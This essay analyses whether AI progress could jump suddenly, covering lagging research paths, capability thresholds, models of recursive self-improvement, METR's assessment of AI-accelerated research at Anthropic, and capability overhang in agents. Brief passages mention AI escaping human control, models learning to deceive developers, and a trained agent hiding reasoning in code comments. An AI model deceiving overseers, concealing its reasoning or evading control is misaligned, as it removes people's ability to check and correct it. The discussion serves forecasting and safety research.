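Progress in language models makes a weak rival easier to overlook, but it also reduces how far ahead the rival would be when it took the lead.

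A missing idea might also be an addition to existing AI, such as a way to learn from much less data. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while Waymo's self-driving cars needed vastly more. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the publication Transformer, reports a disagreement about how soon AI will catch up with people. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, expects this fairly soon, partly because people show that it is possible. He thinks an efficient learner could move easily between subjects. If so, one discovery would improve many lagging skills at once.

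Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, is more doubtful. Running a research laboratory or a chip factory takes practical knowledge nobody has written down, and some of it depends on studies nobody has done. Collecting that experience could take years even with a much better learning method. If Reed is right, a discovery would close one gap, but AI would still lack this practical knowledge and could gain it only slowly.

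### How the transformer arrived

The transformer is a useful test because it is probably the most important change of method in the history of language models. It built on earlier work. Researchers had introduced attention, its central mechanism, about three years earlier to improve machine translation. They had also begun to develop self-attention, which relates the words of a text to one another, before the 2017 transformer paper combined it with several other ideas.

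The transformer's effect was nonetheless much larger than Christiano expected when he guessed that the older design would lag by a factor of three. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models of both kinds and extrapolated the results to larger ones. They estimate that a transformer needed about 77 times less computing than the older design for the same performance at 2017 computing budgets, and about 352 times less at 2023 budgets. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and a later correction to the balance between model size and training data account for 88 percent of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct. These figures are uncertain because their largest models had only about 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and better tuning might have helped the older design.

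Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress in methods has been less smooth than the usual exponential trends suggest. But the transformer's advantage was modest in small models and grew as companies spent more on computing. Much of the benefit therefore arrived over several years. Computing budgets for notable models were growing about fourfold a year. Even if the whole 77-fold gain had come at once, it would have equaled about three years of that growth, well below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial jump.

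A method that works best at large scale may look ordinary in a small experiment, or even worse than existing methods, so researchers may ignore it until somebody pays for a large test. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the importance of such methods as weak evidence against using past progress to judge how large future progress will be.

Byrnes thinks the history of language models supports his view. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* (2026), he estimates that since 2018 improvements to the core learning method, apart from the transformer itself, have made training perhaps ten times as efficient. Much of the remaining progress came from better data, longer inputs and adjustments for particular hardware. For example, training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, cost about $43,000, and a recent project matched it for $73. He guesses that this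 600-fold saving came from cheaper hardware (6 times), better learning methods (5 times), technical optimisation (2.5 times) and better data (8 times).

If researchers quickly find most of a method's gains, a new method should also mature quickly. Christiano's claim that researchers find the easy gains early when investment is heavy would then support both a gradual trend on existing paths and a fast rise on a new one. Byrnes himself calls the history of language models fairly weak evidence. It is also weak because the progress of language models depends largely on data and computing power, while he expects brain-like AI to need little of either. If he is wrong, researchers would have to do the same slow work of collecting data and building computers for the new approach.

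### Which part arrives last

Whole brain emulation, a hypothetical technology for copying a brain in software, shows why the order of discoveries matters. It would require a detailed scan of a brain, enough brain science to turn the scan into a working model, and enough computing power to run it.

The same brain emulation technology would produce a jump if brain science came last, but not if computing power did. Suppose scientists have the scan and the model, but the best computer runs the model at a hundredth of human speed. If computing power doubles every two years, human speed is about 13 years away. The first emulations are slow, rare and expensive, and people have time to see faster ones coming. Now suppose brain science comes last. Computers keep improving for decades while the models don't work, and when somebody finds the missing piece, there may be enough hardware to run thousands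 of emulations faster than human speed.

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude that the danger probably depends on the order of the research. They think emulation would generally be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They are less confident that it might also be safer to scan brains before fully understanding them, since more emulations would then exist at the start. The danger also depends heavily on computer security, because if computing power is easy to steal, emulations might not stay slow or rare for long, even if honest buyers could afford little hardware.

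Advancing brain science early could create a different danger. *a case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that the research could reveal brain algorithms that others would use to build dangerous AI, which is close to the discovery Byrnes fears. According to *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, from the brain emulation group Carboncopies, Randal Koene and Anders Sandberg thought this less likely. They concluded that emulation research might not help AI much, and a project could perhaps copy a brain without learning how its algorithms work. If copying a brain does require learning this, work meant to make emulation arrive gradually might cause a sudden advance in AI.

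### Which gaps are dangerous?

A gap is most likely to cause a jump when people can't make up for it, the rest of the system is already far above human level, and a single discovery could close it. If closing the gap takes years of building factories or collecting data, the change will probably be gradual enough for people to follow. A weak rival to the leading approach becomes a concern if it could go from useless to far ahead before anyone had studied it.

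Outside observers can't easily tell how many gaps remain. If a system lacks two essential parts, supplying one may change almost nothing, so the advance will look unimportant. Supplying the other could then have an enormous effect, even if it was the smaller discovery. Disappointing results from one advance are therefore poor evidence that the next will disappoint.

Gaps in an AI's abilities also do less to prevent harm than to delay economic benefits. Jones points out that making a product requires every link in the chain to work, while an attacker may need to break only one. An AI that was superhuman at software engineering but poor at many other kinds of work could help someone hack the financial system or a virology lab. The attacker would supply the missing skills, just as employees do when AI can handle only part of a job.

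## Could even progress lead to a jump anyway?

Progress can be even on every path and still lead to a sudden jump. The effects of AI may depend on crossing a threshold, so that a small technical gain matters enormously at that point but hardly at all elsewhere. AI may also speed up its own development, so that all the paths accelerate together.

### From apes to humans

Yudkowsky's comparison between humans and chimpanzees also suggests a threshold. A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's and has much the same layout, so ability can apparently rise sharply even while the design changes only gradually. His colleague Nate Soares makes a similar case in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), noting that humans reached the moon without many generations of selection for good rocket engineers. He expects some AI to become good enough at general learning to master physics,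 bioengineering and psychology, probably without being trained for its most impressive feats.

This argument doesn't depend on one path lagging behind the others. All parts of the brain could have grown at the same rate, with the effects appearing only at the end.

Christiano's reply that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology also applies here, and AI Impacts extends it. Evolution selected for short-term physical and social success, and by that standard it is unclear whether humans were further ahead of earlier hominids than those hominids were of simpler animals. A breeder who had selected for human-style achievements from the start could probably have produced animals with chimpanzee-sized brains that were somewhat worse than people at those achievements. AI developers are more like that breeder than like evolution, since they train models directly on programming and mathematics.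 But they can train directly only on what they can measure, and other abilities, such as long-term strategy, could still appear as a by-product.

AI Impacts also doubts that individual intelligence explains human success. Language lets people share inventions, and a person who grew up alone would not build a rocket. If language made the difference, today's models have had much of that advantage from the start, because they learn from human writing. A similar step could still come later if AI systems began to accumulate their own discoveries and share them with one another.

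Another version of the argument is that if tripling the size of a brain has such large effects, adding hardware to an AI might too. AI Impacts answers that by the time AI reached any given level, developers would already be using enormous amounts of hardware, because they would have no reason to leave such a cheap improvement until last. For extra hardware to cause a jump, the opportunity to add it would have to appear suddenly, which would require a jump in something else.

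### Lines that matter to buyers and rivals

The value of an ability may jump even if the ability rises smoothly. For example, a slightly better boat is worth little more than the old one unless it can reach the next island. AI Impacts calls this a payoff threshold and replies with another example. Suppose guns can fire bullets at 100 metres per second, and a gun that reaches 500 would be a hundred times as useful as one that falls just short. Manufacturers will then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to make the faster gun. The buyer gets a much better gun at a much higher price, so value for money hardly jumps.

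The bidding smooths the economic value, but only by making a technical jump more likely, because it gives manufacturers a reason to go straight to 500. AI Impacts acknowledges this and mentions nuclear weapons, which were a sudden advance in explosive power per unit of weight but not obviously in cost-effectiveness. Smoother economic value is not very comforting for AI safety, because a system's ability to do harm depends on what it can do, whether or not it was good value for the company that built it.

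Investors also have to know where the threshold is. If nobody realises that 500 metres per second matters, nobody pays extra to reach it, and the first manufacturer to get there does so by accident and gains an enormous advantage. The reply works better for abilities that companies already want to sell, such as reliable work on long tasks, than for abilities that nobody is trying to build, such as the ability to escape human control.

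A threshold can also be less sharp than it looks. Suppose an AI agent must complete 100 steps without a mistake and has a 5 percent chance of error at each step. It succeeds less than 1 percent of the time. If developers halve the error rate every year, its success rate rises to 8 percent after one year, then to 28, 53 and 73 percent. The agent quickly goes from nearly useless to fairly dependable, but people would have warning over those four years, partly because shorter tasks become practical earlier. At the original error rate, the agent would already complete a ten-step task 60 percent of the time.

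Even progress might lead to a jump when AI passes human ability. People do most of the world's intellectual work, so an AI slightly worse than people might earn little, while one slightly better might take over whole industries. AI Impacts discusses this as a possible reason for AI in particular to have a threshold, since technology rarely overtakes anything as widespread and important as human beings. It finds the argument weak because human skill varies widely and an AI that is ahead of a worker on some tasks will be behind on others.

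The faster AI improves, the less time it takes to cross the range of human skill. Suppose skill at some job follows a bell curve and AI gains one standard deviation a year. Two years after it overtakes the weakest sixth of workers, it has overtaken all but the best sixth. If AI improves four times as fast, this takes six months. Variation in human skill would still prevent an overnight change, but people would have much less time to adapt.

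Even progress can still lead to a jump, mainly in contests between rivals, where a small advantage can decide the outcome. A defender whose software is slightly slower than an attacker's may lose nearly every time, even if the attacker's software improved gradually. AI Impacts allows for a threshold where someone must choose either the person or the machine.

### AI that improves AI

Human researchers improve AI, but AI has so far done little to make those researchers more intelligent. If AI takes over the research, better AI will do better research, which will produce better AI, and so on. In 2018, AI Impacts pointed out that this could look much like a discontinuity if growth sped up enough, though it would not strictly be one, because each step would be only a little faster than the last. AI Impacts was not persuaded that this would happen, because feedback loops are common and very rarely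 run fast enough and long enough to dominate events. It said that quantitative models pointing to very fast growth would strengthen the case, and several groups have since built such models.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask what would happen if AI could do all AI research while the stock of computers stayed fixed. Progress would then have to come from software, which they define as everything except hardware, including training methods, data and the tools around a model. More efficient software would speed up research by letting the same computers run more automated researchers, but each new improvement would take more work because researchers find the easy ones first.

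The balance depends on how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles once. Call that number r. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, while the number of automated researchers has also doubled. Therefore:

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/r − 1)

Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. The table shows how long ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, would take if the first takes six months.

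| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 27 years |
| 1 | 1.00 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.7 years |

Small differences in r therefore matter a great deal. Eth and Davidson estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. They estimate that language-model efficiency doubles about every six months, or quadruples each year, so r is above 1 if effort has been growing less than fourfold a year. Using the number of human researchers as a rough measure of effort, they conclude that effort has probably grown more slowly than that.

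They also expect progress to speed up sharply at first, whatever the value of r, because a company that could automate its research would soon be able to run many times more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. If r were below 1, progress would slow after this initial burst.

Two practical limits could stop the loop. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and training each new generation of models can take months. Eth and Davidson reply that better software also makes experiments and training runs need less computing power, so both could keep getting faster. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 to test whether clever researchers can make up for scarce computing power, but the results were inconclusive.

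### The case for diminishing returns

In most industries, research has not sustained itself in this way. From farming to computer chips, steady improvement has taken ever more researchers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper by nine economists, therefore reject the idea that full automation would be enough to cause an explosion. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress without any growth in human labour or computing power. It occurs when the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

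return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The return to research is the same quantity as r. But Cunningham and colleagues count computing power for experiments as part of research effort, along with staff. They estimate that effort and software efficiency have both been tripling every year, which makes the return exactly 1 rather than higher. They estimate the effect of efficiency on capability from Epoch AI's data, which imply a value of about 6.5 on a scale based on the ECI. A one-point rise in the ECI would then have to make AI research at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent, more productive. Based on engineers' reports of their own productivity, they estimate that a one-point rise has recently made research about 9 percent more productive.

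On those figures, the loop has about 60 percent of the strength it needs, but that result is fragile. Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year across the whole process of building a model. Using that estimate and leaving everything else unchanged would lower the requirement from 15 percent to about 7, and the loop would already be strong enough. They also note that the 9 percent figure has been rising. In a research note for METR (2026), two of them, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, say that an acceleration could fizzle out for several reasons, such as a lack of data or computing power. They do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

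The pace of progress alone doesn't show how strong the loop is. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the loop to an epidemic, with a "reproduction number" that determines whether each improvement leads to larger or smaller ones in the next generation of AI. In this model, the number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress speed up. Progress can also be rapid while the number is below 1 if companies are adding staff and computers quickly.

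### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence about a real company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks, from August to October, studying whether AI was speeding up the company's work. Anthropic gave METR unreleased models' scores, figures on computing power and staffing, and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 employees.

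Their estimate of a doubled pace is for well-specified tasks, relative to March 2024 to October 2025. They said a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, and shows growth since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9 times, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

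METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the change. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists human researchers and does not yet do much of the research by itself. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees gave them with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

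The published case is hard to check. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement published by ETV Bharat, saying that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. His reason is plausible, but the cuts leave outsiders having to trust METR's judgment on the most important points.

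The measurement could be misleading in either direction. AECI consists of tasks with answers that are easy to verify, and AI may be improving more slowly at less clearly defined work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to a normal pace look like an acceleration. On the other hand, the estimate could be too low if the company keeps automating more of its research. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the investigation.

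A year at double the old pace is a jump of only one year by AI Impacts' formula, so the finding matters mainly for what might follow. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. Her reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Capability depends on both software and training computation. If only software progress speeds up, it has to go about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.
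2. Software progress in turn depends on both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of computers for experiments doesn't change, researchers must be sped up by the square of that number, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner, so after several months the necessary speed-up has grown to perhaps 10 times.

Cotra takes this as a sign of how powerful the automation already is. If it compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the same arithmetic shows how strongly limited computing power holds progress back. For overall progress to go from twice its old pace to four times, software progress would have to reach 5.5 to 7 times its original rate, and researchers would have to be 30 to 49 times as fast. That is about five times the speed-up needed for the first doubling, even before accounting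 for the easy ideas having been used up. The loop can still accelerate if each generation of models multiplies researchers' speed by that much, but nobody outside the companies can yet tell whether it does.

### Google DeepMind reports something different

In October 2026, shortly before METR published its findings, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, later described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its recent gains. Both statements may be true. Whitfill and Cunningham point out in their note for METR that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any help that AI gives to AI research, while others reserve it for a loop strong enough to run by itself. If other improvements were becoming harder to find, AI could be contributing a great deal to each new Gemini model without speeding up the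 company's overall progress. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing changes too recent to show up in the October finding.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind may differ, and they may also measure progress in different ways. METR's lower estimate of 1.4 times, which includes other companies' models, is consistent with Anthropic being unusual. Together, the two reports make it likely that AI has begun to speed up research at one or more leading companies. They do not establish that r is above 1 anywhere, because the speed-up could level off once the companies have automated the most easily automated parts of research.

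### What breadth can do about a strong loop

Averaging over many paths offers little protection against a jump if the same AI systems are doing the research on all of them. If progress on each path becomes three times as fast, total progress does too, however many paths there are.

Even progress could make the loop stronger. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of building a model than with others, and they show why this tends to produce a temporary "growth spurt". Suppose building a model requires two processes that each take 50 units of computing. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 to 55, and no further improvement to that process could bring it below 50. The spurt then stalls until AI begins to improve the other process too. If AI instead makes both ten times as efficient, the total falls to 10, and neither process holds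 back the loop in this way.

A lagging path can therefore prevent an acceleration until it catches up. Closing the gap early, while AI is still too weak to do much research, would let people see the effects at a manageable speed. Closing it when automated researchers are already very capable could start the feedback loop suddenly. The same problem arises when adding one missing skill makes a machine's other abilities useful all at once, but here the jump would come with a change in the pace of progress.

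Progress outside software adds more feedback loops. AI that does useful work earns money, which pays for more chips and data, which make better AI. Robots that build chip factories would strengthen this effect. Cunningham and colleagues expect these economic loops to be slower than the software loop, so there would probably be more warning. But the economic loops could also keep an acceleration going after the easy gains from software alone had run out.

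Earlier work on neglected paths can still reduce how far a burst of automated research would go. Some paths have a natural limit. If software uses only 25 percent of a chip's theoretical speed, perfect software could make it four times as fast. Once engineers have raised the figure to 50 percent, only a doubling remains. Earlier work helps less on a path with no nearby limit. It makes the next improvement harder to find, but it also makes AI better at finding it, and if r is above 1, the gain in AI's ability outweighs the added difficulty.

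Several companies at the frontier won't necessarily stay close together, either. If the leader's pace has quadrupled, a company six months behind trails by two years of progress at the old rate. Hanson expects many AI systems of similar ability to change the world together. That would then depend on whether the other companies could automate their research almost as soon as the leader, or whether some rule limited how much of its research the leader could hand over to AI.

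## Does advancing a neglected path early slow progress later?

Developing a neglected path early brings powerful AI closer, but it may also slow progress later, when AI is more dangerous. Christiano roughly estimated both effects in a 2023 argument about language-model agents.

### What a day now buys later

Christiano worried that companies would neglect agents while they built larger language models, and then find the easy gains all at once when agents became profitable. By then the underlying models would be stronger, so the same improvements would produce a more dangerous system. In his view, these gains included both general improvements to agents and the work of fitting an agent to a particular business, since companies would eventually pay for both.

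He guessed that if better agents brought AI progress forward by one day in 2023, later progress would slow by half a day. That is a claw-back of 0.5, where claw-back means the days of later slowdown for each day an advance comes early. He was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9.

Losing a day to get back half a day is a bad trade unless the later time is worth more. Christiano thought it was, since he expected both safety research and regulation to speed up once dangerous abilities were visible. For technical work, he guessed that an extra day with very powerful AI would be worth about two days in 2023, and in many cases much more. If c is the claw-back and v is the worth of a later day relative to a day now, then:

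net value = −1 + c × v

The result is in days of present time. With Christiano's guesses, it is −1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0, so advancing agents has no net effect. The table shows how much the result varies within his range.

| Claw-back (c) | Later day worth 1 day now | Worth 2 | Worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

The trade breaks even when the claw-back, c, equals 1 ÷ v, where v is the value of a later day relative to a day now. If a later day is worth four days now, a claw-back of 0.25 is enough to break even. Christiano thought the value of time for policy had already more than doubled in a few years and would double several more times, which would favour acting early. But nobody has measured c or v, and his range for c includes values that would make the trade a clear loss and values that would make it a clear gain.

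Christiano considered another reason to value later time: AI systems may eventually do much of the safety research, so far more of it could be done in a day. He left this out because the same systems would also speed up work on capabilities. If AI makes all research ten times as fast, the two effects cancel, because a later day is worth ten times as much but a backlog of improvements that would have taken ten days takes only one.

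The formula also assumes that the early advance does no serious harm itself, as one reader pointed out. That assumption was fairly safe for the clumsy agents of 2023 but would be riskier for a large improvement to the best models of 2026.

Christiano strongly discouraged safety researchers from building better agents, because ordinary AI developers were already looking for the same improvements and a few extra people would change little. He mainly defended publishing information about what agents could do. If faster progress on agents did almost no harm, the risk of speeding it up was a weak reason for secrecy.

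### Helping one path or speeding up all of them

In a footnote, Christiano added that the average claw-back across all forms of progress must be zero. If every path moves forward by a day, AI reaches every later stage a day sooner, with no time clawed back. A positive claw-back on one path therefore requires a negative one on another, where gaining a day now brings later stages forward by more than a day.

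Suppose each path supplies a share w of current progress, and the shares add up to 1. Work on a path that gains one day now brings the later stages 1 − c days nearer. Advancing everything by a day brings them exactly one day nearer, so:

sum of w × (1 − c) = 1, and therefore sum of w × c = 0

For example, if a neglected path supplies a quarter of progress and has a claw-back of 0.6, the other three quarters must average −0.2.

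Christiano thought that low-investment paths would usually be above zero, because they can expand easily with more money. He thought probably all software work was above zero, and that improvements in the quantity and quality of computing hardware were well below zero. Suppose that in the last few years before very powerful AI, companies can hire programmers and fix their software quickly but have to wait for chips. Then chips determine when they finish, and an earlier advance in chips saves all of that waiting.

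Christiano noted that if AI companies bought every available processor in 2023, they could train larger models the next year. The next increase would have to wait until TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, made more chips, and the one after that would need new factories. Buying existing chips uses up an easy gain, so he thought the overhang argument applied to it to some extent.

Because the average is zero, making progress more even and making it faster have opposite effects on this calculation. Speeding up every path by a day has a value of −1, however valuable later time is. Shifting effort from the leading paths to a neglected one can have a much higher value. In the example above, suppose developers do enough extra work on the neglected path to gain a day and cut back enough elsewhere to lose a day. The frontier stays where it is for now. The extra work brings the later stages 0.4 days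 nearer, but the cuts push them 1.2 days further away, so powerful AI arrives 0.8 days later.

This is a stronger case for even progress than Christiano's original trade, because it loses no time at the start. It is also harder to carry out, because a company that hires more people to improve agents rarely orders fewer chips to compensate. The calculation also works only for small changes, since a path's claw-back falls as the path catches up with the others.

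### Would agents stay easy to understand?

Christiano also wasn't very worried about better agents because he thought they were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. An agent such as AutoGPT writes its plan in words, divides the work into steps and uses ordinary software, so people can read and judge each step. A good agent design also lets a smaller language model do the same work, and Christiano thought smaller models were less likely to learn to deceive their developers. His estimate without this advantage was close to zero, so any real gain in safety would make the trade worthwhile.

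Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, doubted that the advantage would last. He said AutoGPT didn't work, and he knew of hardly any task where dividing a problem among several copies of a model beat writing a good prompt. When another reader mentioned Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft with several cooperating components, he agreed it was a good example. But he expected companies to get most of their progress by training agents end to end, which means giving an agent long, complicated tasks, rewarding it for the result and letting training change any part of the process that produces it. He thought agents built this way would be among the hardest kinds of AI to check or align with human aims.

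Christiano guessed that end-to-end training would make only a marginal difference to how well agents worked. He expected AI to keep improving by imitating the steps people take and combining them.

Companies have since built agents largely as Habryka expected. In May 2025 OpenAI described Codex, a coding agent whose model it had trained on real programming tasks by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The model learned to run tests repeatedly until its code passed. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes another coding agent in more detail. Cursor, which makes programming software, trained an existing model called Kimi K2.5 further on code, then applied reinforcement learning inside the same software its customers use. When a task grows too long for the model to process at once, the model writes a summary and continues from it. Cursor applies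 the final reward to everything the model wrote during the task, so the model also learns which summaries lead to success.

This approach is now common. *T1* (2026) calls reinforcement learning on the results of running code the "critical path" to autonomous software agents. Some developers also train the scaffold, the program that calls a model repeatedly and gives it tools and memory. *MLExpert* (2026) describes Ornith-1.5, a system that learns to invent tasks, build its own scaffolds and solve the tasks through the same reinforcement learning. In such a system, training also produces the readable structure that Christiano valued.

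Christiano was partly right in predicting that agents trained on results would still write out steps that look understandable, divide tasks into recognisable pieces and use tools made for people. Composer 2 edits files, searches the web and types commands much as a programmer would. But training can change these habits. Cursor noticed that its model had begun to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, or to use no tool except the command line. The company watches for such habits and adds rewards to correct them when necessary. Steps that look readable may also leave out part of the reasoning, and Habryka expected this to get worse as models learned to solve more problems without writing anything down.

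There may be a limit to how much structure developers can move from the scaffold into the model. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) uses simple puzzles to test whether a model can learn to reproduce the behaviour of a whole scaffolded system. It examines the possibility that this requires a larger model than answering each of the scaffold's separate questions. If that holds for practical agents, companies will have a reason to keep some of the structure outside the model, where people can inspect it.

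Habryka's objection is good, and it rules out much of the extra safety Christiano hoped to gain from agents. It doesn't refute the claw-back argument, which would apply equally to a path with no special safety advantage. Christiano said he would still be ambivalent about speeding up agents without that advantage.

### How much unused capability was there?

Claw-back on agents depends on a stock of gains that somebody could have found in 2023. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to measure such gains for techniques that developers add after a model's main training. They asked how much more computing the main training would have needed to produce the same improvement. If a model trained with computing C and then improved does as well as an unimproved model trained with C′, then:

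compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

One of their examples is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters whose developers taught it to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On some tests it beat GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that had taken about 20 times as much computing to train. On those tests, learning to use tools therefore improved the model as much as increasing its training compute more than 20-fold would have. Teaching it to use the tools took about 0.1 percent as much computing as the original training.

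| Technique | Gain, and where it appeared | One-time cost (share of original training) | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | over 20 on facts, maths and dates | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Asking the model to think step by step | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
| LATS, an early agent | over 10 on a coding test | none | about 80 times |
| InstructGPT, trained on human ratings | over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other tests | about 0.3% | unchanged |

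Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues studied gave a gain above 5, usually for less than 1 percent of the original training cost. That is good evidence of a capability overhang. But a gain of 20 on one test is less valuable than 20 times the training, which improves nearly everything. They also relied on other researchers' results, had little confidence in any single estimate, and couldn't tell how large the gain would be if the techniques were combined.

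Many of these techniques also worked only once models were large enough. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives this as part of the reason models that reason at length didn't appear earlier. Letting older models think for longer helped little. If early agents failed for the same reason, extra spending in 2023 would have achieved little, and the path wasn't lagging in the sense used here. Christiano allowed for this possibility when he said technical factors would largely determine how well agents did.

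Later models did have a lot of room to improve after their initial training on huge amounts of text. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that most of the improvement in Claude 3.6 and 3.7 came from post-training, the training that follows this initial stage. Anthropic made those gains on mostly the same underlying model.

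The gains have been much larger in some skills than in others. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected results for thousands of open-weight models. For each amount of initial training, they estimated the score that only the best 2 percent of finished models exceed. On most tests this score hardly rose over time, so newer post-training methods added little to what earlier ones had achieved. On difficult maths problems it kept rising, mainly for models with the most initial training.

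The estimated ceiling for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3 to 94 percent on the maths test between the earliest and latest models in the data, but only from 15 to 52 percent on a broad test of knowledge. Part of the rise probably comes from companies training small models for longer. Even so, developers could have got a good deal of mathematical ability out of small models well before they did.

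Scaffolds alone can still make a large difference to a weak model. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger AI models built scaffolds to help GPT-5.4-mini, a small model from OpenAI, with tests of reasoning about what people think and know. The scaffolded model outscored the plain one in all 72 runs, by an average of 0.275 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best scaffold raised the score from 0.489 to 0.912. The gains were smaller when the model being helped was stronger, because it made fewer mistakes a scaffold could correct.

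*Harness Engineering* (2026), which compares eleven coding agents, describes a system that improves its own scaffold. The system starts as a model that can only type commands and ends up solving 71.9 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. Adding long-term memory raised the score by 5.6 percentage points and adding tools raised it by 3.3, while rewriting the model's instructions lowered it by 2.3. Some models may have memorised answers to this benchmark, so the score probably overstates how well the system would do on new problems. Even at face value, the gains are modest compared with those that Davidson and colleagues reported for weaker models.

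A stronger model leaves less for a scaffold to fix on any particular test, but it can also attempt harder work. Goemans and colleagues think simple additions help less as models improve, while elaborate systems with many tools and steps may help more. If so, each new model partly replaces the scaffolding gains that earlier work used up, which weakens the case for doing that work early.

### Has the overhang been used up?

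Opinions differ about how much untapped ability existing models have. *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, argues that companies race to the next generation of models before they have learned what the current one can do. Several commenters replied that reinforcement learning had already brought out much of the ability that was easy to reach. One thought that spending vast sums on running existing models might show abilities 6 to 12 months early, but that they would be too expensive to be practical. Another noted that Claude 4 Opus solved about 67 percent of a coding benchmark with a very simple scaffold, compared with 74 percent for its best result. The same commenter took the success of reasoning models as evidence that there had been an overhang in post-training, but didn't know how much of it remained.

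A good test, proposed by another commenter, is whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months earlier could match current ones if people used them as well as possible. Ordinary benchmark scores aren't enough for this test because they can understate ability. *The Capability Frontier* points out that they usually come from a single attempt by one model, and that combining models or running them several times often does better. But picking the best of many noisy results overstates ability, so a fair comparison has to correct for both errors.

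Repeated attempts also help to show whether training reveals abilities a model already had. A model that solves a problem in 5 percent of independent attempts has a 64 percent chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts. If reinforcement learning only made such a model find its good answers more reliably, the model without that training should catch up once both had many attempts. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compared fairly small models this way and found that the trained ones stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew, across several training methods and kinds of task. Cursor similarly found that Composer 2's average result and its best result out of several attempts both improved during training.

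An untrained model might still catch up if given far more attempts than anyone has tried. But the results suggest that much of the recent progress in agents came from training that built new ability. Companies need computing power, suitable tasks and time to exploit this kind of overhang, so it is less alarming than one that a clever prompt could release overnight.

Spending on post-training has also grown relative to initial training. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues found that post-training typically cost less than 1 percent as much as initial training. According to a commenter on the same LessWrong post, xAI used about as much computing on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on its initial training. The path that Christiano worried about is therefore no longer neglected, and his estimate of 0.5 is probably too high for the coding agents of 2026.

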